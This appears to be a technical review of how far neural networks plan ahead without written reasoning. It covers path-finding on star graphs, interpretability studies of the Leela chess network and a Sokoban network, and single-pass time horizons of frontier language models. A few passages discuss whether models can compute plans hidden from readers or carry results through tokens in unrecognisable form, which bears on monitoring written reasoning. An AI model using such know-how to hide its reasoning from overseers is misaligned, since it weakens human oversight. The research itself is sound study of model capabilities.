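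| Layers | Rearrangements tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

For two and four layers, the tracked distance hardly changed when the list got longer, which is expected if depth sets the limit. The eight-layer networks combined about 14 rearrangements per layer, so one pass is not restricted to one step per layer. The distance grew almost fourfold each time the number of layers doubled, but three depths are too few to determine the pattern. The formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to networks of the same width predicts only about 31 rearrangements for eight layers. Their accuracy threshold was slightly stricter, but most of the difference probably comes from training.

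Other results in the paper show that a collapse does not by itself reveal a depth limit, because networks can fail to learn things that their depth allows. Constant-depth circuits can perfectly solve one control task, addition modulo 60, but the accuracy of networks trained with a chain still fell to chance when they had to answer without it. On another control with a ceiling of 100 per cent, networks trained without a chain reached only 25 per cent on long lists. Four-layer networks that wrote only every second running product did no better than guessing, although a single pass has ample depth to combine two rearrangements.

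The same caution applies to larger models. He, Fan and colleagues described the even-rearrangement task in words to Qwen3, a family of open language models. The version with 32 billion parameters was right 62 per cent of the time on lists of four and 29 per cent on lists of eight. Without the content of its chain, it scored at most 3 per cent at every length. But four lookups are well within the depth of a model with dozens of layers, and the models lost just as much accuracy on the controls, although the researchers had predicted little loss there.

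They then tested four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the chain with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the four models with scores between 0.13 and 0.33. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition, and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems.

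Shuffling the sentences of the chain lowered performance by at most 0.045, while shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain did. The effect of cutting the chain short closely tracked whether the answer had already appeared.

| Share of the chain kept, AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Chains that already contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
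| 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

These models clearly depended on what they had written. But the highest accuracy possible on the mathematics benchmarks without a written chain is unknown, so the drop in accuracy does not measure how much serial computation the problems require. The models had learned to answer after a long chain, and a model trained differently might solve more of the same problems in one pass. The theorem gives an upper limit on accuracy without the chain, and a model can fall far below that limit for other reasons.

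### Search spread over many moves

A policy can also spread a search over its moves, as long as each move is included in its next input. The two-layer network of Ma and Sojoudi does this on a graph. Without its extra lookahead layers, it evaluates only the neighbours of the current node, yet its moves form a complete depth-first search. To visit 1,000 nodes, it follows 999 edges out and at most 999 back, so it needs no more than 1,998 passes.

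A chess network cannot explore in this way, because it cannot take a move back. Play still adds serial computation, since after each move and reply the next pass starts from the new position with all its layers available. A network that looks only three half-moves ahead can therefore complete a twenty-move plan if the right continuation looks best at every stage. To detect before the first move that the plan fails at the fifteenth, it needs an evaluation learned in training or a longer horizon within one pass.

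The amount of information in each output also matters. A choice among 30 legal moves conveys at most about five bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 at most about 17. A language model's later passes can attend to the stored vectors of earlier tokens, which hold far more. But each vector can supply results only to layers above the one that produced it, so the vectors add parallel computation but no more successive steps. If a search needs more successive rounds than the layers allow, some of its intermediate results have to pass through the tokens, possibly in a form that a reader would not recognise.

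Ten passes through a 15-layer network allow up to 150 successive rounds of attention. Each new choice can build on earlier passes, but only through what the moves, the position or the text record. The network has to work out anything else within the 15 rounds of the current pass.

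## What transformers learn when trained to find paths

The constructions described so far prove that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them by starting from random weights and making small changes that reduce the error on the training examples. Expressivity is the range of functions that a network could compute with some choice of weights, and learnability is whether training reaches those weights. Path-finding on small graphs is a good way to compare the two because researchers who generate the graphs know how many steps each answer takes.

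### Star graphs

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple path-finding task on star graphs. A star graph has a start node in the centre and several arms of equal length. The input lists the edges in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The network has to write out the nodes from start to goal. Only the first node after the start requires lookahead. The arms all look alike near the centre, so the network has to trace the right one back from the goal or follow every arm outwards. It can then find each later node with a single lookup.

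A small transformer with no prior training, a pretrained GPT-2 and a state-space model were each trained on up to 200,000 graphs of one shape. On new graphs of that shape with d arms, the networks were right about one time in d, no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the usual way of training language models, in which the network predicts each token of the answer while seeing the correct tokens before it. Given the correct first node, it can find each later node by looking up one edge. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. When they gave the trained networks a randomly chosen first node, the networks nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there. Because the network can predict the later nodes by cheating, only the first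 node's prediction can train it to look ahead.

Training on one token gives little guidance because a partly correct computation earns no credit. Suppose a network could perform any of ten operations at each step, and one wrong operation anywhere makes the answer wrong. With four steps it has to find one combination in 10,000, and with six steps one in a million. If training also rewarded the result of each step, six steps would take at most 60 trials. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove an exponential bound of this kind under similar assumptions. Real training doesn't try combinations one at a time, so the bound explains why the task might be hard but does not prove that training must fail.

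The transformers did learn the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, which makes every step a lookup. On some of the easier graphs, they also learned it when the researchers hid the earlier answer tokens during training.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then trained six-layer transformers to predict only the first node, which leaves no later nodes to cheat on. They still failed in all 11 runs at each of four graph sizes. So the cheat blocks learning only indirectly, by leaving the network with a problem that is already hard to learn from a single token.

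Five months later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reported several changes that make the original task learnable on small graphs. One can hide parts of the earlier path, vary the length of the arms, choose goals partway along an arm, or train on certain trees and test on stars. Frydenlund argues that each change works because it gives the network smaller versions of the same problem to learn from. None of the methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous.

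Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the networks had to start by listing each arm's first node with its end node. This requires no choice between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The networks found the right first nodes and the right end nodes but could not match them. The hard part seems to be joining shuffled edges into an arm, so star graphs may be a poor guide to searches in which the steps have some meaning.

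### Climbing a tree from the goal

A transformer trained with teacher forcing can still learn to look ahead. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer decoder with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, and the network had to write the path from the root to a given leaf. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. The result probably differs from that on star graphs because a tree can branch at several points along the path, so the later tokens also need lookahead, over shorter distances.

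The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies the start node of each edge to the token for that edge's end node, and copies the goal to the last token. In each later layer, attention finds the edge that ends at the current node and fetches its start node, which is one level higher, so six layers can climb five levels.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with its output on a different tree, chosen to have the same node at the level the layer should have reached. If the layer only passes on that node, the swap should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

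For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at tokens whose original content is no longer needed, and later joins them to the path from the goal. When the researchers overwrote those tokens with values from another tree, predictions did not change for paths of up to four edges, barely changed for five, and changed a great deal for longer paths. If the joined paths still don't reach far enough, the network falls back on a rule of thumb, favouring children that are not dead ends.

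The transformer learns to combine following one edge per layer with path doubling. The analysis covers one small network, and only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

### Merging paths

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found something closer to pure path doubling. Their graphs have one-way edges and no cycles, and the network has to name the next node on a path to the goal. They define an example's lookahead as the length of the correct path or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter. This is how far a search has to go to distinguish the right branch from the others.

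The choice of training graphs greatly affected what the transformers learned. Graphs with randomly placed edges nearly always have a lookahead of one or two, and a lookahead above six is extremely rare. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a training set in which every lookahead up to a maximum is equally common. For each graph, they started with a path of the required length and added wrong branches at least as long. Then they added a path leading into the start node, and more nodes and edges, so that the network could not find the answer by counting a node's edges.

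They trained six-layer networks on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training graphs | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |

A graph of 41 nodes has room for only two branches of 20 steps, so the 49 per cent in the last column is no better than guessing. The 97 per cent below it is the best evidence here that a trained network can search more steps ahead than it has layers. Following one edge per layer would cover six steps, while doubling the distance five times covers 32.

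To trace how information flows from the input to the answer, Saparov and colleagues took one input at a time and changed each attention weight, keeping those that affected the answer or a later important weight. They then replaced each node's name and removed each token's position to see what information the remaining weights depended on. In their account, the vector for each node holds a set of nodes that can be reached from it (or that can reach it). Each layer merges this set with that of a node at the edge of the set, so the set can double in size with each layer.

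An example counted as explained if every node on the path reached the final token through unbroken chains of merges. When the network had trained on the full balanced set, this held for at least 92 per cent of examples at every lookahead tested. For an untrained network, it never held for more than 5 per cent.

However, the method does not establish that the merging produces the right answer. In the network trained on random edges, it found complete chains in 88 per cent of examples with a lookahead of 5, although that network chose the right node only 26 per cent of the time. Some merges are also smaller than they could be. In the network trained on the full balanced set, 69 to 86 per cent joined the largest sets available, depending on the lookahead. Training does not require every merge to be as large as possible, because six layers are more than enough for these graphs. Saparov and colleagues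 think this is why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 fails soon after a lookahead of 14.

### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

The same training became unreliable on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each of several maximum graph sizes, from 8 to 50 nodes. After 236 million examples, the share of runs that had learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they compared networks with between 0.9 and 60 million parameters and found no relation between network size and the amount of training needed. Decoders with the position encoding common in current language models also had difficulty learning the task on larger graphs.

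Learning was still harder on larger graphs when the network wrote out its search steps. In one version, the network had to predict the next node of a written depth-first search. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, so depth was no longer the obstacle. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total. A second version, in which the network first picks a visited node and then one of its unvisited children, gave similar results. The training theorem in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* covers a written depth-first search, but under much easier conditions.

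From these results, Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not learn to search if they are trained in the standard way. That is a strong claim to base on networks of at most 60 million parameters, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently.

### Three steps, five steps, seven steps

Mixed training includes many easy examples. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removed them to test whether a network could discover lookahead when every training example needs the same number of steps. The task again used star graphs, but asked only for the first node on the path from the centre to the goal. All arms have the same length, the node names are random and the edges are shuffled, so nothing near the centre indicates which arm is right, and a network can only guess unless it connects the goal to the centre.

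Distance is the number of edges, or steps, between the centre and the goal. The tests exclude two-step graphs because the answer is the node next to the goal, which a single lookup finds. By the same reasoning, tracing back to the answer in a three-step graph takes two successive lookups. A model passes at a given distance if, for at least one number of arms (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), its accuracy is above guessing and the chance that guessing would do as well is at most 1 in 100,000.

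| Model | Training graphs at each distance | Most steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The researchers trained the small transformer from random weights and fine-tuned (further trained) the Qwen models and GPT-4o. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers put three solved graphs in its prompt instead. They also switched off its written reasoning.

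The small network learned in two stages. First it learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is only as accurate as guessing. Then it either improved suddenly to almost perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs. With three steps and up to five arms, it succeeded. In the successful networks with three or more arms, attention concentrated on the edges of the correct arm and moved from the goal towards the centre in successive layers. With four steps, the network never did better than guessing. Using 16 or 32 layers did not help, and neither did more attention heads or longer vectors.

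This fits the earlier failures. The shortest arms that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried had four edges, a distance at which this network also fails. Frydenlund used the same distance and generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million in total, but the networks still failed on the unmodified task. Memorising a limited set of graphs is therefore not the whole explanation.

The larger models mostly went from nearly perfect to guessing when one more step was added, but the number of steps they could handle did not vary consistently with the number of arms. GPT-4o learned five-step graphs with two, three, five and ten arms but not with four, and the larger Qwen3 model learned them only with four and five arms. Ten arms should be no easier than four, so chance in the training runs probably had some influence. GPT-4o also had only 100 training graphs. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would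 help, because the open models, trained on thousands of examples, failed just as abruptly, but they could not test this on GPT-4o.

GPT-5.4's figure of seven means that it did detectably better than guessing at seven steps, not that it was reliable. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its average score with examples in the prompt was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six. Without examples, it passed at five steps and failed at six. But in the six-step test with ten arms, it got 25 of 100 graphs right, when the threshold was 26 and guessing would get about 10. With so few test graphs and such a strict threshold, the method can miss a weak ability.

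### Further than they could learn directly

Models that had learned a method could use it at distances where they could not have discovered it. Training directly on six, seven or eight steps never got a language model above guessing. Yet models that had trained only on five-step graphs did better than guessing at up to eight. (One passage in the paper implies nine for GPT-4o, but the abstract and the main results give eight.)

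When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on three steps and tested on longer arms, 95 per cent of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm. It had apparently worked back from the goal but stopped before reaching the centre. Larger models made fewer mistakes of this kind.

Xu and colleagues then let the models write the path back from the goal. After about 20 training updates, all the Qwen models could do this, and they were almost perfect even on 20-step graphs, the longest tested. The small transformer also solved most of the 20-step graphs but failed when there were ten arms.

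Saparov and colleagues had found written search hard to teach, but their task was depth-first search, which requires keeping track of visited nodes and returning from dead ends. Tracing one arm of a star back from its end involves no choices. The Qwen models had also learned a great deal from text before this training. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent (2025)* gives theoretical support for the easier case, using networks that write the path from goal to root in a tree and then reverse it.

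Writing out steps during training can also help a transformer later answer without them. Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer to write the whole path back, then removed one token at a time from the beginning of the text it had to produce, until it gave only the answer. The network then solved graphs of up to six steps perfectly in a single pass, twice the distance it had learned to solve on its own. With three or more arms instead of two, however, it still could not get beyond three steps.

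### A learned ceiling and a theorem

The results look contradictory until one asks how each network came by its method.

| How the network gets its method | Layers | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Construction by hand, with enough width | 8 | 33 |
| Training on a mixture of distances | 6 | 20 |
| Training with written steps, then removing them (two arms) | 8 | 6 |
| Training on final answers at one distance | 8 | 3 |

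The first row uses the formula from *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. The figure of 20 is the most that the graphs allowed, so it does not show the network's limit. Xu and colleagues describe that result as nearly perfect lookahead for at least 15 steps and attribute it to the curriculum, which mixes short problems with long ones. A network that can already handle four steps needs only one more repetition of the same operation to handle five. Each layer has its own weights and has to learn the operation separately, but the curriculum lets the layers learn it one at a time. With only five-step examples, the answer would not improve until all the layers were right.

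Saparov and colleagues also used thousands of times as many graphs and let every token attend to every other, so comparing the two experiments does not by itself prove that the mixture was responsible. Frydenlund provides better evidence, because the same kind of decoder that failed on arms of one length learned the task once the lengths varied.

The three-step limit thus comes from the training method. Brinkmann's network climbed five levels with six layers, so eight layers are more than enough for four steps, yet the small transformer failed at four steps even with 32 layers. Unlike a theorem about depth, a failed training run doesn't prove that every setting of the weights would fail, so a single success with another training method would show that the limit can be exceeded.

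Other methods have had some success. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction (2026)* trains networks to predict several tokens at once, and they learn to reason backwards from the goal. The same pattern appears in an eight-layer transformer on star graphs with five arms of four edges each, a distance at which ordinary training failed. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why (2025)* likewise attributes the star-graph failure to optimisation with the next-token objective, since the same architecture can learn the solution when the objective changes.

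Learned ceilings still matter because people use trained networks, not hand-built ones. They also apply at distances of five or ten steps, where the theorems rule out almost nothing. Xu and colleagues argue that if models cannot discover long chains of hidden steps, they will have to write out complex plans, where people can read them. How far these results carry over to language models depends on the training data. Ordinary text contains short and long versions of many problems, so it is more like the mixed training that reached 20 steps than the single-distance training that stopped at three. But a language model is trained on far fewer clean examples of any one kind of search than the 883 million graphs in that experiment.

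## Lookahead found inside game-playing networks

Researchers know how many steps each answer takes in the star graphs they build, but usually not in chess, where a network can find a strong move either by following its consequences or by recognising a pattern. To tell which the network did, they search its vectors for information about future moves, then check whether disturbing that information changes the move it chooses.

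### Testing Leela without its tree search

The 15-layer Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million weights and is rated over 2600 on Lichess without its tree search. The original network receives the preceding positions as well as the current one, so the researchers trained it a little further to use only the current position. They could then alter a piece on the board without inventing a matching history.

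The network scores a move using only the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might also store later moves on the squares those moves involve. They tested this with two techniques.

Activation patching measures how much the output depends on one vector. Researchers make a copy of a position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, then run the network on the copy and save its vectors. Next, they run the network on the original position, but in one layer they replace the vector at one square with the saved vector for that square before running the remaining layers. If the probability of the best move drops, the replaced vector held information the network needed.

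Probing tests what information the vectors contain by training a simple formula to predict a fact from them, such as where a piece will land later in the game. If the formula is accurate on new positions, the vectors contain that information in an accessible form, although the network may not use it. Patching can show that the network uses a vector, but not what the vector represents.

### The third half-move

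Jenner and colleagues use "move" to mean a half-move, or one player's turn, so their third move is the first player's second. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a solution at least three half-moves long. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself failed, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the right line internally. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original collection was 47 per cent.

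In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the square that differed between the two versions of the position. The square h4, where the third half-move lands, became important in the middle layers, and g6, where the first half-move lands, became important in the late layers. The averages over all puzzles followed the same order.

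In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third half-move reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55. The altered positions were chosen so that the change strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from patterns both networks know.

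Each layer has 24 attention heads, which gather information separately. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight connecting these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, and the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

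The researchers also found heads that follow the way pieces move, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third half-move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. In puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third half-move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading its landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, so the network seems to compute some consequences of the third half-move as well.

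Their probe predicts where the third half-move lands. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1),

where h_y is the vector at y, h_1 is the vector at the landing square of the first half-move, and U and V are tables of learned weights. Applied after layer 12, the probe was right in 92 per cent of puzzles. On a copy of the network with random weights it reached only 15 per cent, so most of its accuracy depends on what Leela had learned. Such a high figure is possible only because every puzzle has one best line and Leela had solved it.

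Patching the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### The fifth and seventh half-moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines in the same network. It reports lookahead "up to seven moves ahead". These are also half-moves, and the first is the one the network is about to choose, so the seventh is the player's fourth move.

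Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The fifth half-move had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had last moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It had almost no effect when the player recaptured on the square where the opponent had just landed. Ranking the groups of puzzles by the third half-move's effect gave the same order, and ranking them by the seventh's gave partly the same order. The head in layer 12 also carried information directly from the fifth half-move's landing square to the first's. Cruz infers that the network uses similar mechanisms to look different distances ahead.

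The evidence for the seventh half-move is weak. In 2,200 suitable puzzles, patching its landing square had a small effect that varied by puzzle type, and a probe predicted the square only slightly better than it did with a random network. Cruz thinks seven is close to the network's limit. A full tree of seven half-moves would be far too large for one pass, so any lookahead that long would have to follow very few lines.

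Probes also recovered the opponent's replies (half-moves two and four), although patching had shown no clear effect for them. The network may therefore represent these replies less directly.

Cruz then tested whether the network compares different lines. Of four million puzzles, 609 met the conditions, which included two first moves with a probability of at least 30 per cent each and a clear continuation after both. Disturbing the third half-move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is consistent with the network comparing the two lines, although the groups of puzzles were small, with 36 to 111 in each.

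A newer Leela network, also with 15 layers, appears to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel. Lin and colleagues broke its vectors down into features, patterns that represent things such as the squares an enemy rook defends. They took the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most likely moves. On average, only 7 per cent of the combined set belonged to both moves, and when the network was confident, less than 2 per cent did. They also observed lookahead in one position, but did not measure how far it extends.

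### Solutions that the last layers reject

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek determine which move Leela would choose after each layer by removing what the later layers add. In many puzzles, the solution ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues.

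They repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles, again counting in half-moves. The landing square of the third half-move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict it with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. (That chess term counts only the winner's moves, so a mate in two takes three half-moves.)

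The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move in 68 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a learned, general preference for safe play, which suits most positions. They found a direction in the layer 13 vectors that makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted the vectors the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

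Leela's training search, run on the forgotten puzzles, gave the correct move an average of 93 per cent of its visits, so the training target did not cause the network's errors. The network had probably never been trained on such positions, and it applied a preference that usually works.

The mate on h7 that the newer Leela network missed could be a similar case. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose from 28.8 to 91.7 per cent. They attribute the original error to the network giving too much weight to defence.

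A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the solution lay beyond the network's horizon.

### Strong players with unknown horizons

A correct answer doesn't show how far ahead a network looked. Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer, with 16 layers, learned to predict how the engine Stockfish would evaluate each move after searching for 50 milliseconds. It solves 95.4 per cent of their puzzles. Few of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers, but this could be a store of evaluations that already reflect Stockfish's search. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead internally, but nobody can tell from its results alone.

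The network's choices are even harder to interpret in winning positions. The training data labelled every forced mate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five can receive the same top score. The network sometimes switches between such plans and fails to finish the game. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked like certain wins.

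Networks of similar depth can differ considerably in strength. The 15-layer network of Monroe and colleagues, choosing each move in a single pass, was rated above the 16-layer transformer, which used about 56 times as much computation per move. When Monroe and colleagues compared much smaller networks of similar size, they gained 83 rating points just by changing how the network represents the relations between squares.

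Forced mates seem to be a more direct measure of lookahead, because the number of half-moves is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested the same 15-layer network on mates of different lengths.

| Mate in | Half-moves to mate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% |

But the network ran again after every reply, so a network with a short horizon could still solve a mate in five if it ranked the right move first each time. The failures are just as ambiguous, because the right move ranked second in 71 per cent of the puzzles this network failed.

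After about two thousand more steps of self-play training, the network solved 81 per cent of the mates in four, with no additional layers. Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of the same depth on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a large mixed set of puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 rating points.

### Plans that grow over time in Sokoban

Recurrent networks can extend a plan by running for longer. In Sokoban, a single player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, taking one action per step. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level impossible.

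*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that applies three layers three times before each action, for a total of nine successive layers. Unlike Leela, the network keeps its internal values from one action to the next. These values form grids that cover the board, and many of the grids each correspond to one direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box there will later move in that direction. Some grids predict movements more than ten steps ahead.

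Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on these stored plans. After every action, they erased the 59 grids that hold the plans, so the network had to recompute them from its latest observation. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other grids reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan grids reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues report that Thomas Bush and colleagues had already used probes to find such plans and had suggested that the network searches from both ends.

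More rounds of computation give this process more time. When researchers showed the network the first position for ten rounds (90 successive layers) before letting it act, the solve rate rose by 4.7 per cent. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the extra time helps most on levels with long solutions, and the plan a probe can read from the network becomes more accurate during the pause. In one comparison, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six extra rounds prevented the mistake.

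Taufeeque and colleagues also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. The network, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level. Leela cannot continue a calculation in a comparable way because it computes each move from the board alone.

### Horizons and layer counts

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that a transformer might spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so deeper networks could search further. If each layer handled one half-move, a network could look ahead at most about as many half-moves as it has layers.

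| Network | Successive layers | Furthest step detected |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, tested by Jenner and colleagues | 15 | Third half-move |
| Leela, tested by Cruz | 15 | Fifth half-move, with weak signs of the seventh |
| Sokoban network, tested by Taufeeque and colleagues | 9 per action, with memory | More than ten steps |

The chess results are all below 15 half-moves, but they fit a true limit of seven or 30 equally well. The Sokoban network can plan more steps ahead than its nine layers because its plan carries over from one action to the next.

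The evidence on Leela's mechanism does not fit a scheme of one half-move per layer. Under that scheme, information about the fifth half-move would have to pass back through the fourth, third and second in successive layers, but Cruz found that a single head can carry it directly to the first. Leela's playing strength also grows unevenly across layers. Sandmann and colleagues measured a rating of 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10 and 2268 at the end. The ratings for the middle layers may be too low, however, because Leela was not trained to convert those layers' vectors directly into moves.

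Training networks of different depths hasn't settled how depth limits lookahead. Ruoss and colleagues found a plateau at about 16 layers, but this may be because their deeper networks were narrow or because longer lookahead rarely changes the best move. The mate results decline gradually, but they end at nine half-moves. Testing the proposed limit of a 15-layer network would require mates in eight, which take 15 half-moves.

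A six-layer transformer learned to search 20 steps ahead on graphs, so the number of layers is not a general limit on lookahead. But that network was given the whole graph, while a chess network has to generate future positions itself. For chess, little evidence supports the conjecture, and no test has decisively refuted it.

### Lookahead that these tests would miss

Patching and probing can show that a network looks at least a certain distance ahead in some positions, but not that it never looks further.

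The chess tests start from a solution the researchers already know and check the squares in that line, so they will usually miss any long line the network follows to reject a tempting alternative. Cruz examined rival lines only to the third half-move, and looked no further than the seventh in any puzzle, so longer lookahead could not have been detected.

Patching one square can also miss information that the network stores in several places. Lin and colleagues found three features that carry information about a bishop's control of h7 to the h7 square. Cutting all three off from the bishop's square lowered the probability of the queen's mate on h7 only from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent, while a stronger intervention on the same features lowered it to 0.7 per cent. A small effect from patching may therefore mean that the rest of the network compensated. Likewise, a probe may fail because the information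 is stored in a form too complicated for the probe's formula.

The results also depend on the choice of positions. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their results were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. A horizon of three half-moves found in difficult puzzles with sacrifices may not apply to a quiet opening.

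The tests could also overstate how far a network looks ahead. The square where a rook will give mate in three half-moves may already matter as a threat in the present position. Comparison with a weaker network reduces this problem, but Cruz acknowledges that the tests cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for lookahead to the third half-move is strong because the results from patching, the attention head and the probe all support it. For the seventh, the effect is small and the probe does barely better than chance, so both results could reflect a learned association between kinds of position and kinds of move.

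## How frontier language models perform without written reasoning

The companies behind the strongest language models do not publish the weights, so outside researchers can't search the vectors for future moves as they did with Leela. They can still measure how hard a question the model can answer without writing anything else first. Several groups have expressed this difficulty as the time a person takes to answer the same question.

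### Horizons in minutes

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a person needs. (The lookahead horizon is a different quantity, because it counts steps.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure for models that may reason in writing, and others have since applied it to immediate answers. They estimate the human time t for each question, record how often the model is right, and fit the curve

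p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^b,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, H is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is 1 and p is one half.

An answer with several digits may take more than one forward pass, but the later passes gain only the digits already written.

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, December 2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes on mathematics without written reasoning, and that the horizon of leading models was doubling every nine months. The horizon is measured by how long people need to solve the problems. Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times for the median participant in AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong students, so most people would take longer.

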